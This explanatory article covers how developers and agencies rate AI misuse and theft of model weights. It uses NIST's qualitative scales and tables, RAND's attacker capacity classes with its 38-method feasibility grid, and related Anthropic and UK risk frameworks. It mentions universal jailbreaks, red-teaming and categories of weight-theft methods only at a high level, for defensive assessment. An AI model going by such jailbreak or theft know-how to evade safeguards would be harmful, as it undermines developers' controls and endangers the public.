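# Qualitative risk rating for AI misuse and theft of model weights

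## What is being rated, and why numbers are scarce

Qualitative risk rating means grading a risk in words such as "low" or "very high", or in coarse scores from one to five, instead of stating a measured probability and a measured loss. AI developers, governments and outside researchers apply it to two kinds of event that are hard to count, misuse and theft of model weights. Misuse is when someone uses an AI model to cause harm through access that the developer offers, such as an ordinary subscription. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds a copy can run the model without the developer's controls. A person, group or state that might misuse a model or steal its weights is called a threat actor.

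### How theft leads to misuse

A developer that sells access keeps the model on machines it controls. It can block a request, monitor or close an account, and tighten its rules after problems occur. Logging in with a stolen access key counts as misuse rather than theft of the weights, because the developer can cancel the key.

A thief who has the weights faces none of this. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) listed only two other things such a thief needs. One is the model's architecture (its structure before training), which is harder to keep secret than the weights and which the thief might infer from them. The other is computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent for about 750 words. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The prices date from 2024, but the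 gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it explains why a copy is worth stealing.

Stealing model weights does not directly injure anyone, and assessors usually treat it as an intermediate event. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assesses, among other things, how likely the company's Claude models are to help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Two of the several routes to that outcome involve theft. A threat actor might steal the weights to get a private copy without safeguards, or an attacker might steal them and spread an unguarded version that someone else then uses. Anthropic thought the second route unlikely, partly because the thief would have to circulate the copy without the company noticing and acting against it.

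The impact of a theft depends on who ends up with the copy and what they do with it. A rival firm that wants to save on training would cause very different harm from a group that wants a weapon. The impact also depends on what the thief could have obtained for free. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

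The theft itself does cause some loss, however. The developer loses valuable property and, according to RAND, national security may suffer as well. Whether this loss counts as risk depends on the definition, and the international standards differ. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The theft of a model damages a company's objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, and on that definition a theft matters mostly for what comes after it. Another Anthropic framework lists unauthorised copying of weights as a critical safety incident, regardless of any harm that follows.

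Because theft of the weights can lead to misuse, an assessor can easily count the same harm twice. They may rate the impact of theft "very high" because of the weapons someone could make with the copy, then count those weapons again under misuse. It is cleaner to write out the chain of events and rate the likelihood of each step once: someone tries to steal the weights, the attempt succeeds, whoever holds the copy tries to cause harm, and the harm occurs.

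### The terms of a rating

Likelihood is how probable an event is under a stated condition. A shop owner, for example, might put the chance of a break-in this year at one in fifty. Impact is how much harm follows if the event happens, such as the loss of £20,000 of stock. A control is any measure that makes the event harder, such as a steel shutter. For an AI model, it might be a classifier, a separate program that screens requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Residual risk is what remains once controls are counted, since a burglar with a cutting tool may still get through the shutter. An ordinal scale has levels in order but no fixed distance between them. A four-star hotel ranks above a two-star hotel, for example, but the stars don't measure how much better it is.

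A rating of residual risk assumes that the controls are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic first deployed models with blocking classifiers in May 2025 but did not run the classifiers on this contractor traffic until April 2026. They were therefore still off for these chats when Anthropic published its February ratings. The users were contractors, not the general public, which limits what follows from the episode, but a rating should also account for controls left off by mistake.

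Likelihood causes more confusion than the other terms because people don't say what it is conditional on. In an invented example, a group has a 2% chance of stealing a developer's weights each time it tries. If it makes twenty independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If the chance that such a group makes these attempts in any given year is 5%, the chance of a theft that year is 0.05 × 0.33, or about 1.7%, and the chance over ten years is roughly 15%.

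An assessor could therefore correctly describe the same threat as 2% per attempt, 33% given that someone tries, or 1.7% per year. On most verbal scales, these figures would not all get the same rating. A security team that wants to know whether its defences would hold needs the figure that assumes someone tries, while a government weighing weight theft against floods or epidemics needs the yearly one. The 33% also assumes that attempts are independent. A thief learns from failed tries, which raises the figure, and a defender who spots them can close the gap, which lowers it.

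### Marginal and absolute risk

A rating also needs a baseline. In its risk reports, Anthropic assesses each risk against two. Marginal risk is what one developer's systems add to the risk from everyone else's. Absolute risk is the risk the whole industry would impose if all developers had similar models and practices.

A developer's marginal risk can be much smaller than its share of the risk the whole industry adds. In a hypothetical market of ten developers with equally capable and equally guarded models, the chance of a certain kind of attack this year is 10%. If any one developer withdrew, the chance would fall only to 9.9%, because the threat actor would go to a competitor. If all ten withdrew, it would fall to 2%. Each developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of 0.1 percentage points, and the ten reports add up to one percentage point, but the industry as a whole has added eight.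 A developer whose model is far ahead of the rest has a large marginal risk, because the threat actor has nowhere else to go.

Marginal reasoning attracts suspicion because every company in a crowded market can use it to excuse itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks that the company wrote and can change, contains some checks on this reasoning. Anthropic commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small. If industry-wide risk is high and the company goes ahead partly on a marginal argument, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors. Where the argument plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report.

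Outside readers have mostly welcomed the double assessment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, treats it as a way for Anthropic to signal concern about industry-wide risk. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) was glad that the August 2026 edition still answered both questions, though he thought it odd that the core list of threats still left out cyber attacks.

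The terminology is not quite settled even within one company. Anthropic's scaling policy also uses "absolute risk" to mean the risk that remains after its mitigations, which is the same as residual risk. Readers comparing the policy with the February report need to watch for this change in terms.

### Words, scores and probabilities

People who work with risk standards such as IEC 31010, a guide to assessment techniques, sort estimates into three kinds. A qualitative estimate uses words, for example rating likelihood "unlikely", impact "high" and risk "moderate". A semi-quantitative estimate puts numbers on the levels and combines them by a rule, so a likelihood of 2 out of 5 and an impact of 4 out of 5 might give a score of 8 out of 25. This score has no unit and can look more like a measurement than it is. A quantitative estimate has units, for example a 1% chance per year of at least a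 thousand deaths. ISO/IEC Guide 51's definition of risk allows all three, since one can express both probability and severity in words or figures.

European regulation leaves the choice open as well. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but the estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". The drafters' examples range from a single score of "moderate" or "critical", to a risk matrix (a table that combines a likelihood level and an impact level into a risk level), to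 a matrix filled in with percentage ranges and euros of damage.

The Code is stricter about the next step, deciding whether a risk is acceptable. For the main risks it names, a company must define measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin for weaknesses in the assessment itself, including the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The tiers must be defined by model capability, and estimates of risk are optional. The company therefore measures what its model can do on a test. How often anyone will use that ability to hurt people remains a judgement, which the Code lets the company express in a word rather than a number.

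### Why nobody has the frequencies

Insurers rate the risk of house fires using records from many houses, but almost no comparable records exist for theft of model weights. As of 2024, RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Terrorists have used chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic describes those attacks as rare and their casualties as limited, and they are mostly evidence about a world without capable AI models.

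Counts this small leave the true rate very uncertain. Suppose that ten developers each go two years without a theft, which makes twenty developer-years with no event. A common statistical rule divides three by the number of observations to get an upper limit at 95% confidence, which here is about 15% per developer per year. An assessor could not tell from this record whether the true rate is close to zero or as high as one in seven.

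Even this assumes that a theft would be discovered. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice, and a state that has stolen a model has strong reason to keep quiet. When RAND's researchers compiled a list of possible attacks, they accepted a few advanced methods as real because several experts testified that states had used them, although no public evidence existed. Misuse has the same problem. Anthropic pays specialists to search private online spaces for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get a model past its safeguards across a wide range of questions. By February 2026 they had found none, but the company conceded that it could not easily tell whether none existed or the searchers had failed to get into the right places.

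There is a growing record of detected cases. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) contains case studies of operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include fraud, cyber operations and biological misuse. Such cases show that people attempt misuse, and they provide information about methods and motives, but they can't be used to calculate how often people try. The number of detected cases rises when more people misuse Claude, but also when the detection team improves, and nobody knows how many attempts went undetected.

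Public incident databases have a different weakness in that they can count publicity along with harm. The AI incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, includes an entry titled *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), which is about the publication of a risk report. Anyone who tallied entries to find out how often AI causes damage would count that report as a damaging event.

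Better detection would not solve the whole problem, because models and their controls keep changing. Only one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's September report involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. Even if a rate could be calculated from those cases, it would mostly describe other models. Anthropic also says it has repeatedly altered its classifiers to make them more robust and to save money. Old records of house fires stay useful because houses change slowly, but records of AI misuse start to become outdated with the next model release.

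Laboratory tests produce numbers, but these are no substitute for the missing ones. Many of these tests try to measure uplift, the extra ability a threat actor gains from using a model. In one trial that Anthropic reported, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on the graders' scale, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%. Every participant still made critical errors. Anthropic did not repeat the trial on Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time of the February report.

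The result is informative about the model, but it is difficult to estimate the likelihood of an attack from it. Anthropic says this is because it does not know how skilled real threat actors are, experts disagree about how much hands-on know-how matters, and its tests use safe stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. A ratio of test scores also does not measure how many people would attempt an attack.

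Assessors work without the frequencies in three ways. Some rate each factor on an ordinal scale and combine the levels, as in the scales of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Others argue from the evidence to a verdict in words, as Anthropic does in its risk reports. A third group builds numerical models, using experts' estimates in place of the missing data to produce a probability or an expected amount of harm.

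## Rating threat actors by capability, intent and targeting

Computer security teams have long had to rate attackers without reliable data on how often attacks happen. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) sets out a method for doing so. NIST wrote it for US federal agencies, and private organisations can use it voluntarily. An assessor picks a threat actor and an event, rates several factors on five-level scales from Very Low to Very High, and combines the ratings with lookup tables. NIST offers the scales and tables as examples that each organisation can adapt.

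The threat actor's capability, intent and targeting (how deliberately it has singled out this victim) affect how likely it is to start an attack. Weaknesses and controls affect how likely the attack is to succeed. One table combines these two likelihoods into an overall likelihood, and another combines that with the impact to give a level of risk.

Suppose an organised criminal group wants to steal a developer's weights, and the developer's security team wants to rate that risk for the coming year. This example uses NIST's scales and tables.

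### Whether the group would try

NIST defines the levels for threat actors roughly as follows.

| Level | Capability | Intent | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very High | Very sophisticated expertise and ample resources; can create its own openings for continuous, coordinated attacks | Wants to cripple or destroy a core function; hides its methods only as far as the goal requires | Uses reconnaissance and earlier attacks to pursue one organisation, down to particular employees, suppliers and partners |
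| High | Sophisticated expertise and significant resources; several coordinated attacks | Wants to undermine critical parts of a core function, now or later; very concerned to avoid detection | Uses reconnaissance to pursue one organisation and its key staff |
| Moderate | Moderate expertise and resources; several successful attacks | Wants to obtain or alter specific sensitive information; concerned to avoid detection | Uses public information to pursue specific valuable organisations |
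| Low | Limited expertise and resources; one successful attack | Wants sensitive information or disruption; unconcerned about detection | Picks a class of valuable organisations and takes whatever opportunity arises |
| Very Low | Very limited expertise and resources | Wants to disrupt or deface; unconcerned about detection | May have no particular target |

The criminal group has competent hackers and some money. It reads public material to learn which companies have the best models, and it wants to steal a model's weights without being noticed. The security team rates it Moderate on capability, intent and targeting.

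The team may have some evidence for the capability rating, such as the group's past crimes. Evidence of targeting could come from the developer's logs, although a group that works from public information leaves little trace there. The team has only its judgement to rate intent, unless an informant or an intercepted message reveals what the group wants. Some critics doubt that anyone can rate intent.

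NIST's intent scale also fits weight theft poorly, because it measures what the attacker wants to do to the organisation it attacks. A group that wants to copy the weights and leave the developer unharmed rates only Moderate, even if it plans to use the copy to do terrible harm to others. An assessor concerned with harm to the public would have to rewrite the scale.

Each level also has a score out of 10 and a range out of 100. Moderate covers 21 to 79, more than half of the scale, while Very High covers only 96 to 100. The security team could score one group's capability at 75 and another's at 25 and still report both as Moderate.

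The team now has to turn the three ratings into a likelihood that the group starts an attack. NIST provides no table for this, but it does not expect an attack from a threat actor that knows it lacks the capability, doubts that the attack would achieve its aims, or isn't targeting the organisation. The factors therefore work more like conditions than points to add up. For example, a group that knows it lacks the skill to steal the weights won't try, however much it wants them.

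The team decides that the group is "somewhat likely" to start an attack this year, which is NIST's wording for Moderate. This is purely a judgement, and the team can't check it against a figure because NIST describes the likelihood of attacks only in phrases. NIST does give figures for accidents and natural events, where Moderate means between one and ten times a year.

Attackers also respond to defences, which NIST calls threat shifting. They may delay, choose a less protected victim, add resources or change their method. If a rival developer improves its security, the group might target the developer being assessed instead. An attack on that developer would then be more likely, even though neither it nor the group had changed.

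### Whether it would succeed

The team has more evidence about weaknesses in its own systems, because it can inspect them. NIST rates the severity of a weakness partly by the state of the control that should fix it. Severity is Very High if no control exists or is planned, Moderate if a control is partly in place and somewhat effective, and Very Low if the control is fully in place, tested and effective. The team also considers conditions that it can't easily change. A computer with no network connection is less exposed to remote attack, but a developer that sells access to its model has to keep the weights on machines that serve customers.

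Suppose the developer restricts access to the weights and monitors large data transfers, and hired testers failed to get through. The team judges that an attack by this group would be unlikely to succeed and rates that likelihood Low. The test supports this rating, but the team must still judge whether the testers were as skilled and patient as the criminals. NIST gives no formula for combining the group's capability with the severity of the weaknesses. RAND's five operational capacity classes for weight theft, which range from amateurs to the best-resourced states, make this judgment more specific.

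If an assessor has identified no weakness or condition that an attack could exploit, NIST treats the likelihood of harm as Very Low and does not require further consideration of the attack in that assessment. This could mislead a team that barely looked for weaknesses, because it would get the same rating as a team that searched thoroughly and found none.

### Reading the risk off the tables

NIST's table for overall likelihood has the chance that an attack starts down the side and the chance that it succeeds along the top.

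| Attack starts | Success: Very Low | Success: Low | Success: Moderate | Success: High | Success: Very High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: Very High | Low | Moderate | High | Very High | Very High |
| Start: High | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High | Very High |
| Start: Moderate | Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Start: Low | Very Low | Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Start: Very Low | Very Low | Very Low | Low | Low | Low |

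The attack has a Moderate likelihood of being started and a Low likelihood of succeeding, so its overall likelihood is Low. The team rates its impact Very High because the developer would lose its most valuable property and national security might suffer too. NIST reserves that level for events that could have several severe or catastrophic effects, such as major financial loss or loss of life. The impact rating is again a judgement, since nobody has a record of the harm such thefts cause.

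| Overall likelihood | Impact: Very Low | Impact: Low | Impact: Moderate | Impact: High | Impact: Very High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood: Very High | Very Low | Low | Moderate | High | Very High |
| Likelihood: High | Very Low | Low | Moderate | High | Very High |
| Likelihood: Moderate | Very Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Likelihood: Low | Very Low | Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
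| Likelihood: Very Low | Very Low | Very Low | Very Low | Low | Low |

A Low likelihood and a Very High impact give a Moderate risk.

Changing a single judgement by one level can change the final rating. If a second test goes worse and the team raises the likelihood of success from Low to Moderate, the overall likelihood becomes Moderate and the risk becomes High. The same happens if the team leaves success at Low but decides that the group is "highly likely" to try.

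Other changes do not affect the risk rating. If the developer improves its security until the likelihood that an attempt succeeds is Very Low, the overall likelihood stays Low and the risk stays Moderate, even though the real chance of theft might have fallen tenfold. To bring the risk down to Low, the team would also have to lower its rating of how likely the group is to try, which the developer has much less power to influence.

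### Choosing the rule

An organisation needs judgement to choose the table, but not to look up the answer in it. NIST lets the organisation replace the likelihood table with another rule, such as taking the higher or lower of the two likelihoods, using only one of them, or calculating a weighted average.

In the example, the lower of the two likelihoods is Low, so the risk is still Moderate. The higher is Moderate, which makes the risk High. The average depends on the numerical scores behind the ratings. If the team gave the attack 50 out of 100 for starting and 12 for succeeding, the simple average is 31, which is in the Moderate range and also makes the risk High.

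The choice would be easier if the levels stood for probabilities, because the chance that an attack both starts and succeeds can never be greater than the chance that it succeeds. NIST's table breaks this rule in places. For example, an attack that is almost certain to start but unlikely to succeed gets an overall likelihood of Moderate, although its likelihood of success is Low. NIST says its likelihoods are scores based on evidence, experience and judgement, not likelihoods in the statistical sense. This explains the table, but it also means that "Low" can't be read as a probability. Critics have found further errors in tables of this kind.

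NIST says that the rule should also reflect how much risk and uncertainty an organisation will tolerate. Two developers could therefore agree completely about the criminal group and still publish different ratings because one is more cautious. Outsiders can only tell that this is the reason if the developers state their rules, as NIST asks them to.

An organisation faces a similar choice when it has very little evidence, as with sophisticated attackers who stay hidden for long periods. NIST describes a range of conventions, from assuming that the attack is certain to come in the foreseeable future to assuming that an attack nobody has observed is unlikely. In the example, the risk would be High if the criminal group were certain to try and Moderate if it were unlikely to try. Since so few thefts of weights are known, the choice of convention could easily affect the rating more than the evidence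 does.

### The case for rating factor by factor

Defenders of factor ratings can argue that a numerical model would need the same judgements. Someone would still have to decide how likely the group is to try, but would write 12% instead of Low. Factor ratings at least make such decisions easy to see, and NIST warns that a quantitative assessment loses much of its rigour when subjective decisions are buried inside it.

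NIST's template for attacks has thirteen columns, including the threat actor, its capability, intent and targeting, the weaknesses, the likelihoods, the impact and the risk. A critic can therefore dispute one entry and accept the rest of the row. For example, an outside expert who thinks the group has already begun scouting the developer's staff can raise targeting from Moderate to High and see whether the risk rating changes. NIST also asks assessors to write their reasons next to each value, so a later team can check whether those reasons still hold.

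The template has a column for how well founded the threat is. NIST calls an attack "confirmed" if the organisation has seen it, "expected" if its peers have seen it, and "predicted" if a trusted source has only forecast it. The next level down is "possible", for an attack described by a somewhat credible source. With this column, readers can tell whether a Moderate rating is based on incidents or speculation, which they could not tell from the final rating alone.

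The method also needs no software or long study, whereas NIST notes that the expert time and tools required for a quantitative assessment can outweigh its benefits. A developer could rate dozens of combinations of threat actor and event, then focus on the few that look worst. NIST considers a qualitative assessment with only a few factors appropriate early in a system's life, when information about threats is vague. Developers of new AI models are often in this position.

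Finally, the method works without data on how often attacks occur. An assessor can roughly judge the threat from a criminal group that has never stolen a model by considering its skills, its aims and the developer's defences. The factors also suggest different remedies. If the risk is high because an attack would probably succeed, the developer can improve its controls. If it is high because of the impact, the developer might prefer not to build the model, or to delete old copies.

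These arguments are stronger when an organisation uses the ratings to decide what to fix first than when it uses them to tell the public how large a risk is. NIST cautions that risk assessments often do not measure risk precisely. It also says that having so few levels makes it hard to rank risks, and that experts may reach very different results unless each level has clear definitions or examples.

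### Applying the method to misuse

NIST designed the 2012 method for attacks on an organisation's computer systems, but misuse often requires no such attack. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) covers this case, giving developers voluntary guidance on general-purpose models that could seriously threaten public safety.

The guidance, AI 800-1, is a second public draft. Digital Policy Alert's *Updated guidelines on managing misuse risk for dual-use foundation models* (2025) records that the consultation closed in March 2025 and shows no adoption of a final text. NIST has since published AI 800-3, on the statistics of model evaluations, and AI 800-4, on monitoring.

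In the draft, NIST asks developers to write threat profiles before they train a model. A profile names the threat actor, the harm, the chain of tasks that leads to it, and which of those tasks the model could help with. One model capability may need several profiles. For example, a criminal organisation and a state would use automated searches for software flaws differently, so a developer should assess the two separately.

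The developer then estimates the likelihood and impact for each profile, in numbers and in words if possible. It should consider the threat actors' motivation, willingness and capacity to cause harm, which are close to intent and capability in the 2012 guide. It should also consider what they could do with other tools and which obstacles would remain with the model's help. For example, someone who gets good advice from a model may still be unable to buy the materials they need.

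The draft contains no five-level scales or lookup tables, but NIST suggests that developers consider it together with the 2012 guide, so a developer could rate a threat profile on the older scales. Targeting describes how closely the attacker has studied the developer in the case of weight theft, but for misuse it would have to describe how likely the threat actor is to choose this model over a competitor's, which depends heavily on what the competitors offer.

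NIST also asks developers to consider how many malicious actors may exist. The number matters much more for misuse than for theft, because far more people can open an account than can break into a well-protected company. Suppose a thousand people each have a 0.1% chance per year of seriously trying to misuse a model. An assessor who rated them one by one would call each "highly unlikely" to try. If they act independently, the chance that at least one tries in a given year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

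Suppose the invented criminal group also uses the developer's model to write fraudulent messages. It is almost certain to try this, so the likelihood of starting is Very High. The developer's controls stop some of the messages, so the likelihood of success is Moderate, and the overall likelihood is High. The impact is Moderate, because victims lose significant sums but nobody dies. On NIST's tables this makes the risk Moderate, the same as the original rating for the theft of the weights, so a manager who saw only the final column could not tell constant fraud from a rare disaster.

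If theft of a model's weights could significantly increase the risk of misuse, NIST advises developers in its draft to assess the possible thieves' motives and sophistication, consider the threat from dishonest employees, and hire testers where relevant. If a developer relies on keeping a model confidential to manage misuse, NIST recommends that the developer build it only after sufficiently reducing the risk of theft.

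NIST acknowledges that developers may be unable to match the time, money and niche expertise of a real threat actor, and that a realistic imitation could be dangerous or unethical. To compensate, it suggests giving testers extra help, such as more access to the model or a task divided into easier pieces. It also asks developers to compare their past predictions with what actually happened, where possible. These comparisons would eventually produce a record of whether the judgements were right, which the 2012 method lacks.

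### British ratings of threats

British agencies rate threat actors in a similar way but assign probabilities to some of the terms they use. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024), the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) rated the uplift from AI separately for three groups: highly capable states, a middle group that included organised cyber criminals, and less skilled hackers. It expected the least skilled group to gain most in phishing and other deception, though from a low base.

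The NCSC takes its probability words from a yardstick shared by British intelligence analysts. "Unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35%, "highly likely" 80 to 90%, and "remote chance" no more than about 5%. The UK government's National Risk Register scores likelihood from one to five. For malicious risks, assessors consider the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability. In the 2023 edition, a score of three meant a chance of 1 to 5%. An attack with a 3% chance would be a "remote chance" on the NCSC's scale but score three out of five in the Register. Both systems publish their percentages, so each is clear on its own, but readers can't compare the words and scores directly.

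### Evidence for a misuse rating

An assessor who rates misuse still needs evidence about what the model adds. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts this evidence into three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use. The framework helps show how much evidence supports a rating, but it does not produce one.

A misuse is plausible if a model could help with it at all. Developers usually investigate this through red-teaming, in which people act as malicious users and try to get the model to do something harmful. Its main advantage is that developers can do it before release. A single success shows that the misuse is possible, but a failure does not rule it out, because a better prompt or additional tools might have worked. Goldstein and Sastry therefore suggest a safety margin, in which an assessor might still treat the misuse as plausible if the model falls just short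 and further training could close the gap. They acknowledge that "plausible enough" is a judgement with no standard measure.

Performance means how well the model does the job, and whether it does so better than the alternatives. Goldstein and Sastry describe an exercise in which students got chatbots to suggest pathogens that might cause a pandemic. The exercise attracted attention from policymakers, but it did not compare the chatbots with an ordinary search engine, so it could not show any uplift. Later studies that made a comparison had less clear results.

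Some experiments get closer to real conditions. Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model, and measured how often the legislators' offices replied. The response rate for the AI letters was only a few percentage points lower. This is good evidence that someone could fake public opinion this way, but it doesn't show whether anyone wants to. A comparable experiment with weapons would be unethical.

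At the observed use stage, Goldstein and Sastry look at whether people actually misuse the model, what they do with it, who they are and how often they do it. Developers can monitor their own services, while journalists and outside investigators can look for misuse of models that anyone can download. This is the only stage that provides direct evidence of intent, and it can correct mistaken ideas about who the threat actors are. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that publishing encryption source code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. The threat came instead from criminals, who used encryption to hide their activities.

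For an assessor using NIST's scales, plausibility and performance mostly inform the ratings of capability and success, while observed use informs the rating of how likely someone is to try. Nobody can observe misuse of a model before people have access to it, so a developer rating a new model before release must base that last rating on what people did with older models.

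## Scoring how feasible weight theft is for each class of attacker

An assessor who uses NIST's capability scale has to decide what counts as "significant resources". RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* gives figures for people, time and money instead. It sorts attacking operations into five classes, lists 38 methods that could help someone steal a model's weights, and scores how feasible each method is for each class. The scores help show which controls a developer needs against each class.

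RAND wanted developers and governments to mean the same thing when they discuss security. Companies that set their own requirements can disagree widely about what it takes to stop a foreign intelligence agency. This disagreement matters more when a breach could hurt people outside the company, as the theft of a powerful model could.

### The five classes

RAND calls the classes operational capacity categories and describes the most capable operation in each roughly as follows.

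| Class | People and time | Budget | What the operation starts with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists; skilled hackers attacking at random |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Professional hackers working alone; strong groups on low-priority jobs |
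| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure; insiders have less money and skill but significant access | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
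| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

The classes mark points along a continuum. They form an ordinal scale with very uneven gaps, since the budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5.

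Each class describes a type of operation, so the same organisation can fall into more than one. A strong hacker group belongs in OC2 when it attacks casually and in OC3 when it commits its best people for months. The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. An assessor therefore can't simply assign a country to a class, and has to judge how much it wants these particular weights before scoring feasibility.

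In the previous section's example, the security team rated a criminal group's capability Moderate. In RAND's terms, the group would be OC3 if it put about ten experienced professionals on the theft for several months, and OC2 if one capable member tried for a few weeks. The team may not know which is true, but it can look for evidence about headcount and money more easily than evidence of "moderate expertise".

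Each class by definition has all the capacities of the classes below it. This works well for budgets but less well for insiders. An employee who can reach the weights but can't hack is in the same class as a syndicate that can hack but has no access. RAND grouped them because a robust defence against either requires similar investment, although the two defences only partly overlap.

### The methods in the grid

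The 38 methods fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- gaining difficult access to data or networks
- unauthorised physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, which means working through people

For each method, RAND searched for evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real digital system. It also accepted a method without such evidence if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely. The vast majority of the methods have been used in practice.

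The grid scores each of the 38 methods for each of the five classes, giving 190 scores from 1 for low feasibility to 5 for high. Eight methods score 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, the classes that represent states. A developer that wants protection only from criminals and insiders could leave those eight out of its plans.

### What a score measures

Two experts asked whether a criminal group could use a certain method may imagine different criminals and victims. RAND therefore gave all its experts the same definition of a score, which is roughly the likelihood that a single operation from the attacker class can carry out the method successfully in the real world. Several conditions refine this definition, and each affects how an assessor can use the score.

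The scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with only widely available security. If a method targets a particular defence, the experts had to assume that the victim has that defence. A developer with much stronger security can't read its own risk from the grid, because the scores mostly describe the danger before it added its controls.

A method succeeds if it directly helps the attacker steal the weights, which excludes breaking into a random office device that leads nowhere. Other steps may remain, so a high score doesn't mean that theft is likely. If a theft takes three steps, and each has a 50% chance of success once the one before has worked, the chance of completing all three is 0.5³, or 12.5%. An attacker may also have several ways to take the same step. If five independent methods each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about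 41%. The scores don't show which methods form a chain and which are alternatives, so the assessor has to work that out.

Each score describes whichever member of the class is best at that method. In OC3, one score may describe a disgruntled employee and the next a criminal syndicate. Read together, the OC3 scores can therefore suggest an attacker with an employee's access and a syndicate's skills, who would be stronger than either.

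The likelihood also combines whether the victim has the weakness, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker is willing to go ahead despite the cost and risk. NIST's method separates willingness from capability. Merging them makes a low score harder to interpret. For example, the methods under physical access include a military takeover. A powerful state has enough soldiers to seize a building, so a low score for that state would have to reflect reluctance. A war could suddenly end that reluctance without any change in the state's capability.

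Willingness here means only that an attacker who needs this method to get the weights would use it. It doesn't cover whether anyone wants the weights, so an assessor who needs a likelihood per year still has to judge how many operations of each class will target the developer.

### How the experts produced the scores

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at companies that build the most advanced models, eight of them in information security, and four were independent AI experts who had previously worked at such companies. The others were six national security officials who specialise in information security, six security experts from industry and two specialists in insider threats. More than half of the group therefore had useful inside knowledge of the developers, but the fourteen current employees also had a stake in how demanding the resulting requirements would be.

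The experts first estimated feasibility using the shared definition. RAND then showed them tentative scores and asked for corrections, and finally held workshops where they could discuss the scores in person. This process lets someone who knows of a particular case correct everyone else. It may also keep opinions close to the tentative scores, since people often adjust too little from a number they have already seen.

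Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. If nobody challenged a score, the experts may have agreed with it, or few of them may have examined it closely.

The final scores are rounded, approximate averages. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of single numbers, so RAND could not calculate a mean and looked for the "center of mass" of opinion. Another team with the same interview notes might place that centre slightly differently. A single score also does not show how far apart the opinions were. If half the experts favour 1 and half favour 5, the centre is 3, the same as if everyone had said 3.

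RAND set aside expert opinions that existing evidence directly disputed. If an expert said that a class of attacker could not use a method, but several members of that class had already used it, the opinion did not count. This rule is sensible, but it is more likely to raise scores than to lower them, because a few known cases can refute the claim that a method is infeasible, while a lack of known cases is only weak evidence that a secretive state cannot use it.

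### Where the experts disagreed

RAND found that experts' opinions varied relatively little on the four categories of ordinary digital attack, but widely on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and difficult access to data or networks. These are areas that academics study less or that fewer attackers can enter, so the experts had less shared evidence.

The experts also agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. An expert from a private company would have judged such attacks without knowing about those cases, which may explain part of the disagreement.

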